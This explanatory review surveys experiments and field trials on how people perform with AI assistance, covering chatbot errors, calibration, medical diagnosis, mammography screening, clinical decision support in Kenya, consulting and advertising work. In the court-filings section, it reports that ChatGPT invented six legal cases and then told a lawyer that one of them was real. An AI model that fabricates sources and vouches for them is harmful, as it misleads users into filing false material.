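The word "surrender" describes a state of mind that Shaw and Nave didn't observe directly. Someone who found a problem too hard and expected GPT-4o to solve it would also adopt its answer, and participants had no warning that it would often be wrong. When participants asked GPT-4o for an answer, they rejected 20% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones, so they did some checking but still missed most of the errors.

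In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem. On that problem, 46.9% of participants without a time limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with one. Participants with a time limit didn't open the chat more often than the others.

In the combined data from Shaw and Nave's three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no AI and when the AI was right. Hurried people who used the chatbot regularly scored 71.3% when it was right, far more than anyone managed alone. Shaw and Nave say that a correct AI buffers the effect of time pressure, but it raised accuracy without making that effect smaller.

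In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave when they asked for its help, compared with 20% among participants without bonuses or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were more discerning and not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The money may have made them check harder, and the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong.

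### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose people keep behaving as they did in the first experiment, gaining 25 points when the AI is right and losing 15 when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, access helps on average when

25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 15/40 = 37.5%.

The unrounded figures put this break-even point at 36%. The same calculation for the other experiments gives quite different results.

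| Experiment | Right without AI | Right when AI is right | Right when AI is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even points for the second and third experiments are rough estimates, because each person answered only one problem without AI. In the second experiment, the two columns with AI include only people who opened the chat at least twice.

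Bonuses and feedback raised the break-even AI accuracy from 31% to 53%, because they improved people's unaided accuracy by 22 points but their accuracy with a correct AI by only 12 or 13. The people who were best at rejecting wrong answers therefore needed a more accurate AI to benefit from it. A wrong AI also lowered their accuracy more, by 19 points compared with 12, because they would have got more problems right alone.

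The break-even applies only to augmentation. On the same assumptions, people in the first experiment would score 31.5% plus 39.5 points times p, where p is the AI's accuracy. They would beat the AI alone only if its accuracy was below 52%, so synergy would be possible only with an AI whose accuracy was between 36% and 52%. With a 95% accurate AI, they would score 69%.

That last figure shows how unlikely it is that behaviour would stay the same. People who found that an AI was nearly always right would probably consult it on more than half of the problems. If they consulted it every time and copied every answer, they would score 95%. The break-even would then equal the average participant's unaided accuracy of 45.8%, so copying any AI more accurate than that would beat working alone.

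The AI's errors would probably change too. Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and people might reject less tempting ones more often. They also picked at random which problems the chatbot got wrong, whereas a real model tends to fail on harder ones. If people would often have missed those problems anyway, the model's wrong answers lower their accuracy less, but its right answers on easy problems also raise it less. Over months of use, people might also lose some of their own skill, which would lower the break-even because they would have fewer right answers to lose.

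### Who corrects a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The fluid intelligence test took two minutes.

Across the experiments, people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7% of the time. With each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it were 4.4 times as high. The odds were 0.46 times as high with the same increase in need for cognition, and 0.37 times as high with the same increase in fluid intelligence.

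In the second experiment, fluid intelligence didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the analysis seems to have combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so someone who adopted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones would look average. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition used the chatbot less, which probably gave them some protection from its wrong answers. Once they had asked it, they were not reliably better at resisting those answers.

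These results don't separate skill at checking the chatbot's answers from skill at solving the problems. Fluid intelligence helps people solve such problems with or without AI, so the more intelligent participants may have rejected a wrong answer because they already knew the right one. To separate the two skills, researchers would need to know how well each person solves similar problems alone, but participants with chatbot access answered at most one problem without it.

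Trust is separate from reasoning skill, and whether it helps depends on how accurate the AI is. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the risk is greatest when the people keenest to use AI are the least likely to question it. This is true when the AI is wrong half the time, but the accuracy of people who trusted AI also depended more on whether the chatbot was right. They would therefore probably do better than sceptics with a very accurate AI.

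### Knowing how good one is

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured people's ability separately from their knowledge of that ability. They showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of unaided participants. Participants knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

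Ability was the share of photographs that a participant put on the right side of 50% without AI. Calibration was

−|average confidence − accuracy|,

also measured without AI, with 0 as the best possible score. This measures whether people know how good they are overall, not whether they know which of their answers are right. Most didn't know. Average confidence was 10.6 points higher than average accuracy.

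The AI raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%, but 68% of those who had it still did worse than the AI alone. The next table shows the gains that Caplin and colleagues' estimates imply for people one standard deviation below or above average on each measure.

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

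People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI. More confident people tended to lose out when the AI was right, presumably because they stuck to their own view, while less confident people tended to lose out when it was wrong. People who did better on a short intelligence test gained slightly less, as did people who were better at the task.

Caplin and colleagues didn't randomise calibration, so the well-calibrated participants may have gained more from AI for another reason, such as taking more care. They cite evidence that even short training can improve calibration, but they didn't train their participants, so it remains unclear whether training would increase the gains from AI.

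### Working alone and working with an AI

People who solve problems well alone don't always do best with an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann separated the two abilities using answers from 667 people in the ChatBench data. Their statistical model gives each question a difficulty and each person two scores, one for working alone and one for working with a chatbot. The correlation between the two scores was 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.54.

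The abilities are probably less separate than this suggests. Most people answered only three questions alone, which is a very short test even for a model that allows for noise. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even in that group, two scores predicted people's answers better than one.

People's solo ability raised their accuracy about half as much when they worked with a chatbot. An advantage in ability that would raise someone's chance of being right from 50% to 73% alone would raise it only to 61% with the chatbot.

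Riedl and Weidmann then looked at collaboration skill, the part of people's performance with AI that their solo ability doesn't predict. This skill helped more on questions the chatbot usually got right by itself. It may have more to do with getting the right answer out of the chatbot and accepting it than with catching errors, which should help more on questions the chatbot got wrong. That would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that people often left out something essential when they asked GPT-4o a question. The evidence is modest, because letting the skill's effect vary between questions improved the statistical model's predictions only slightly.

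They suggest that collaboration skill depends partly on *perspective-taking*, here meaning working out what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. To measure it, they had a language model score each user's messages from 0 to 5. Messages scored higher if, for example, the user corrected a misunderstanding or asked for an explanation at a particular level, and lower if the user wrote "answer this question" without including the question.

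People with higher scores did better with the chatbot. Scores were less strongly linked to how well people did alone, and that link could have been due to chance. However, the difference between the two links was only just statistically significant. People also got better replies from the chatbot on questions where their own messages scored higher than usual. A stable trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't easily explain that.

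However, a message that sets out the whole problem could score well and get a good reply even if its writer never thought about what the chatbot knew. When Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the length, spelling and readability of the messages, the link between a message's score and the quality of the reply became stronger, but they accept that they can't establish cause and effect. Their measure also reflects how people deal with chatbots in general, so it doesn't show whether people know where a particular chatbot fails.

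### Does AI level people or widen the differences?

Researchers disagree about whether AI helps weaker performers catch up or lets stronger ones pull ahead. In the photograph experiment, it helped the weaker performers catch up. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles shrank from 5.8 points to 3.9, a fall of 34%. They calculate that it would have fallen by 61% if all participants had known how accurate they were, because the least able were also among the worst calibrated. The 61% figure holds only if better calibration would cause the larger gains.

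Riedl and Weidmann report that AI reduced the spread between people by 59%, measured as variance. Measured as standard deviation, the reduction is only about 35%, close to the 34% in the photograph experiment. Some of the reduction is a ceiling effect, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Some students worked alone with the AI and others in groups of four. Individuals and groups that scored lower before seeing the AI's answers gained more from them, with a correlation of −0.55. But this pattern can appear even when the AI makes no difference, because unusually lucky or unlucky first attempts tend to be followed by more typical ones. The results also varied less after the AI's advice, which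 luck alone wouldn't explain.

Individuals working with the AI were right on 69% of the puzzles, compared with 68% for the AI alone. Groups that saw the AI's advice before talking reached 79%, and groups that talked before seeing it reached 75%. With so few participants, none of these results was significantly better than the AI's.

In Natali and colleagues' study, the AI's advice seems to have reduced errors more than discussion did in the groups that talked first, the only ones in which the two effects can be separated. Combining those students' individual answers gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice, with another minute to talk, reduced it to 19. The extra minute may account for some of the second reduction. The researchers nevertheless conclude that talking to other people improves performance the most.

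Some levelling follows from arithmetic. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and side with the AI in a fraction f of disagreements, whoever is right. Then

accuracy with AI = f × AI's accuracy + (1 − f) × accuracy alone.

If f is 75% and the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who scores 80% alone will score 87.5% with the AI, and someone who scores 50% alone will score 80%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 7.5. With an AI that is right only 40% of the time, the gap would shrink by just as much, but both people would score lower than they do alone, at 50% and 42.5%, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the AI helped anyone.

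Riedl and Weidmann cite a field experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues as evidence that AI can widen the gap between strong and weak performers. AI advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. Unlike someone answering a multiple-choice question, a business owner has to decide which suggestions to follow and then carry them out, and no maximum score limits how much the strongest can improve. Wu and colleagues' puzzle solvers also showed signs of a widening gap, but only once they no longer had the AI.

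In Shaw and Nave's study, people with higher fluid intelligence were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. This suggests that the same AI could narrow differences in accuracy between people when it is right and widen them when it is wrong. If so, more accurate models should narrow these differences more on tasks with definite answers. This is only an inference, because the chatbot was equally unreliable for everyone.

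Riedl and Weidmann propose another way to reconcile the findings. They argue that AI makes solo ability less important and collaboration skill more important, so the people who do best with AI are partly different from those who do best alone. The overall spread in performance still shrank in their data, but it might not on open-ended work, where small advantages could build up over a long project.

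### Does checking matter more as models improve?

It is unclear whether skill at the task will matter less, and skill at checking more, as models improve, because the evidence on task skill mostly compares having an AI with not having one. Riedl and Weidmann compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama and found no sign that solo ability mattered less with the better model. Solo ability also didn't matter less on questions where the chatbot was stronger.

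These comparisons use odds, and the same advantage in odds is a smaller difference in percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. The advantage that raises someone's chance of being right from 50% to 61% would raise a 90% chance to only about 93%. In that sense, task skill matters less with a better AI, because everyone gets most answers right.

There is even less direct evidence about checking. Shaw and Nave measured how often people rejected wrong answers, but their AI's error rate stayed at about half throughout. No experiment covered so far measured people's checking skill separately and then gave them AIs of different accuracy, so the claim that this skill becomes more important as AI improves is an inference.

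Only part of that inference follows from arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a person can get better at checking the AI's answers by catching more of its errors or by rejecting fewer of its right answers.

| Improvement in checking | Gain when AI is right on 80% | Gain when AI is right on 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 10 more of every 100 errors | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10 fewer of every 100 right answers | 8 points | 9.6 points |

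As the AI improves, average accuracy depends less on the human's skill at catching its errors and more on their skill at recognising its right answers. Catching errors could still matter more overall if the few that remain are very harmful. It is also essential for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the human, because the team can outperform the AI only if the human corrects some of its errors.

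A better model may also change how AI harms people's answers. Riedl and Weidmann simulated cases in which a person would be right alone but wrong with a chatbot. With Llama, about 60% of these cases came from questions the model usually got wrong. With GPT-4o, about two thirds came from questions the model usually got right, which suggests that people had asked badly, misunderstood the reply or rejected it. Better checking would fix only some of those failures.

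In the same simulations, people working with GPT-4o gave wrong answers to about 15% of the questions they would have got right alone, whether their solo ability was low, middling or high. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people with higher fluid intelligence were better at correcting the chatbot. Perhaps ability helps most when the wrong answer is tempting but careful thought can expose it. On tasks where checking an answer means solving the problem again, task skill should remain important however good the model is.

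Even if people's skills stay the same, how they rank when working with AI may change when the AI does. Using a dataset in which the AI gave fixed advice without conversation, Riedl and Weidmann separated people's judgement from their deference, which they measured as how much better people did when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Deference varied between half as much and almost as much as judgement did from person to person. A deferential person does well with an AI that is usually right but badly with one that is often wrong, so an employer who picks staff by their results with one model may find that other people do better with the next model.

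## Trials in medicine and office work

Many of the people in the experiments so far were students or online participants who answered short questions for small payments. Doctors, nurses and lawyers know more about their cases, are usually busier and are responsible for the result. Researchers have now run several large trials with these professionals. But the trials in working clinics have no score for the AI alone, so they can't test for synergy.

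### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or one that used an image-reading AI. The AI sorted the scans into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises.

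| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

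The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a rise that large but doesn't establish that the rate fell.

The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, they would have fallen by only 0.6. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead doctors to treat tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell which from its results.

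These results are much better than those of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI's predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. But the MASAI trial had no group in which the AI alone or a single unaided radiologist read the scans. The AI also determined how many people read each scan, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI's marks on the scans and how much from this sorting. Some other trials tested an AI alone but not a human-AI team. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and no specialist checked its readings.

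### Doctors diagnosing with language models

The best-known trial of doctors with a language model is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

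Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but on only 18 answers, three for each case, and its lead over doctors without GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a language model writes easily but a hurried doctor may not. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0), so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

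In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 other doctors with a customised version of GPT-4, using the same pool of cases and the same scoring. A member of the research team first showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the AI. Some doctors consulted it from the start. Others answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers, and the AI compared its own assessment with theirs and commented on the differences.

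Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Both groups of doctors scored lower than the AI alone, but not significantly.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to make decisions about patients' care with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the 2024 trial as the only randomised test of open-ended diagnosis, but its author chose studies selectively and excluded preprints, including Everett and colleagues' work.

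*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations help doctors decide when to accept an AI system's advice. The system searched guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then answered multiple-choice questions using Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the system's answers and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

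Chanda and colleagues say that the doctors were no more accurate than the system on its own. Readers can work out the full pattern from the paper's counts.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI was right on 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about 5 points more than the doctors who used it. The doctors rightly overruled it 31 times and wrongly overruled it 61 times, so the trial shows augmentation without human correction or synergy. Under-reliance was again more common than over-reliance, which occurred 17 times.

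The citations affected both errors.

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger in the bottom row, where doctors who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. This accounts for only 15 errors. When doctors saw no supporting citation, they wrongly rejected the AI 33 times and wrongly followed it twice. They ended up right in 70% of disagreements when they thought a citation supported the AI and 53% when they didn't. Even when no citation seemed to support the AI, it was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where either it or the doctor was right.

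The figures don't prove that citations caused the difference. Doctors judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged the passages more generously. The trial also had no group that simply took a second look at each question. The researchers used only questions for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, which probably made the AI look better than it would in a clinic.

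### How a right answer gets lost

A model that does well alone can fail to help its user at two points. The user may not give it the information it needs, or may not accept the right answer when it comes. For cases that the person would get wrong alone,

share corrected = P(AI gives the right answer in use) × P(person adopts it | AI gives it).

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases when it has all the facts but on only 70% when users describe the cases, and users adopt half of its right answers. Users would then correct 35% of their mistakes. If a better model were right on 99% of cases with all the facts, but users still left out the same details, they might still correct only about 35%.

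Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured losses at both points. They gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having it. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

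The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, first when the researchers gave it the full description and then in conversation with participants.

| Model | Full description | Conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So between 18 and 32 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 31 were lost because participants left out one that it had mentioned. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so the chatbots failed to provide even augmentation on this task.

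Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important details, and the participant added more later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

Participants seem to have left out the right conditions mainly because they couldn't tell them from the wrong ones the models also suggested, rather than because they distrusted the models. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

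Choosing what to do was harder even for the models, which chose correctly 56.3% of the time when given the full description. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot. Better communication could have raised their accuracy only part of the way from 43% to 100%.

Two common tests of medical chatbots, exam questions and simulated patients, would have missed these problems. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models that played patients, the chatbots did better than they had with real people, and the results varied less.

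In Chanda and colleagues' trial, the AI had the complete question, so its users could lose accuracy only by handling its answer badly. But Goh and colleagues suspect that many of their doctors wrote poor prompts. Everett and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because their doctors pasted in the whole case and came much closer to the AI's score than Goh's did. However, Everett's customised AI also set out points of disagreement, which may have made its answers easier to accept, and the two trials had different doctors and graders. Neither trial separates the effect of poor prompts from the effect of how doctors handled the AI's answers.

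Giving the AI more information, such as the doctor's answers, can also make its opinion less useful. Everett and colleagues told their AI to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its assessment seemed to drift towards the doctor's answers when they were in the same message. Its agreement then partly reflected the doctor's own opinion, so a doctor who treated it as independent confirmation would give it too much weight.

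Written cases also leave out the work of collecting the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the doctor is questioning the patient. Such a system could remind the doctor to ask a forgotten question, but it could also narrow the doctor's thinking before they have all the facts.

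### An AI that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. In 2025, Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in, so the officer doesn't need to describe the case to it. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice.

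*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to officers whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the AI. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

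The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which makes the result less precise but shouldn't favour either group. They also saw only the notes, which is a more serious problem. An AI that reminds officers to write more down can make care look better without changing it, and the largest improvement, 32%, was in recording the patient's history. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

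A later randomised trial by a mostly different team measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was higher with the AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

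The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit, or slight harm. However, experts who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes more often rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, in line with the earlier study.

The officers left much of the alerts' good advice unused. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Some of the officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record, such as how ill a child looked. Still, this is strong evidence that people lose much of an AI's benefit even when the AI has the information it needs.

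Neither study tested the AI alone, which would have been difficult because the tool comments on an officer's work and doesn't examine the patient.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A tool that helps on average can still do serious harm in some cases. Joint Activity Testing is a method for finding such cases by testing people separately with an AI's good, mediocre and bad predictions. Its developers describe one such test in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the test condition, they saw no AI output, an algorithm's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

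The researchers measured how well the nurses' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, the nurses did this 53% to 67% better with the algorithm's best predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means that nurses were equally concerned about both kinds of patient, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

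The article gives no overall score for the algorithm, but it reports that nurses alone easily handled some cases on which the algorithm did badly. The nurses and the algorithm together could have done better than either alone if the nurses had kept their own view in those cases. Instead, the nurses followed the algorithm, and notes explaining its prediction made no significant difference.

Such a tool could still do more good than harm overall, even though the losses are larger than the gains. Suppose each prediction were either as helpful as the best ones or as misleading as the worst. Using the least favourable figures, the tool would improve nurses' average performance as long as fewer than 31% of its predictions were misleading. If 5% were, the average would rise by about 44%. But a hospital would still want to know about the 5%, because nurses might get to those patients too late. The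 researchers are building software for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in showing that the testing is needed, but their advice to report the AI's failures separately is sound.

### Consultants and advertisements

In office work, too, an early trial showed that an AI can make skilled people worse at a task it can't do. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed to be too hard for GPT-4 without a good deal of guidance. The consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with notes from interviews and recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

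On a separate set of tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants with the AI worked about 25% faster and produced better-rated work. The trial therefore shows that consultants often failed to notice when a task was beyond GPT-4's ability, not that they should have avoided using it. Models have since improved so much that the same problem may no longer be difficult for them.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a task with no single right answer. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The AI could do everything a human partner could, including sending messages, rewriting the text and choosing images, and it could generate new images with DALL-E 3. The teams produced 11,024 advertisements. People rated the quality of the advertisements, and Ju and Aral then ran advertisements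 on the social network X, where they appeared about 5 million times.

Teams of one person and an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two people. Since a human-AI team has half as many workers, this implies that it made about three quarters as many ads in total. The human-AI teams wrote better text, and the human-human teams chose better images. On X, better text led more people to click and to keep reading the report, while better images lowered the cost of each click. These advantages largely cancelled out, so the ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

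The people with an AI partner sent more messages about the task and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Those who delegated more produced better text but not better images, so they seem to have delegated work the AI didn't do well along with work it did. Their advertisements were also more alike, which would matter to an employer who wants to test many different ideas but may not matter to one who needs a single good advertisement.

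Ju and Aral compared human-AI teams with pairs of people rather than with a person or an AI working alone, so their results don't establish augmentation or synergy as defined here. Their participants came from the general US population, and professional designers might have gained less from the AI or used it differently.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for such comparisons. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Every Penda officer with AI Consult who answered a survey thought it had improved their care, but about a third didn't respond, and the later trial didn't confirm a benefit to patients.

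### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide a rare public record of AI errors that got past the person responsible for checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for submitting a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. That answer was weak evidence, because whatever led the model to invent the case could also lead it to confirm it. Searching a legal database would have exposed the error in minutes.

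The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves, so not all of the errors were made by professionals.

The count can't show whether models or lawyers are getting worse. It depends on

filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share the filer misses × share the court discovers.

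Suppose lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 2% of them contain an invented citation. If the lawyers miss a quarter of those, the courts receive 50 faulty filings. A few years later, a better model invents a citation in only 0.5% of filings, but lawyers use it for 200,000. If they still miss a quarter, the courts receive 250 faulty filings. That is five times as many, even though the risk per filing has fallen by three quarters. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they probably find a larger share of them.

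The list shows that people sometimes don't check even when checking is easy and the penalty is serious. It doesn't include the invented citations that lawyers caught, so nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate from it. It also lacks an AI-alone comparison, which would require having the same model write complete filings without a lawyer and counting the errors.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

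Laboratory researchers can choose cases in which the AI is often wrong or the person needs help, but most patients in a clinic have ordinary problems and recover whatever the clinician does. Judging by Korom and colleagues' figures, reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI. Yet in the later trial at the same network, treatment failed for only 2% of patients. Most of the errors reviewers found evidently had no visible effect within two weeks, so even a tool that prevented many of them might barely change the failure rate.

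Such low rates also make benefits hard to detect. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial planned with 35 doctors per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in their scores. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per group, and more if each clinician saw many of them. Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than 4,700 per group. They estimate that a trial of rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would need more than 100,000 patients. The MASAI trial got a clear result on cancer detection partly because it had more than 50,000 women in each group.

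Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, but the trials don't isolate that effect. In the nurses' test, a mistake harmed nobody. A nurse on a ward would have more reason to question a surprising prediction and could look at the patient again or ask a colleague, so the test may overstate the damage from bad advice. But a nurse with several patients may have less time to question a prediction than a student with ten written cases. The court filings suggest that fear of punishment doesn't reliably make people in a hurry check more carefully.

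Workflow affects whether people can use good advice. An early version of Penda's tool gave feedback only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda later considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change the plan. The final version therefore checks each part of the record as soon as the officer finishes it. When heavy use slowed the tool down, Penda's engineers rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. These problems would not appear in laboratory experiments, where participants wait for the advice before they can go on.

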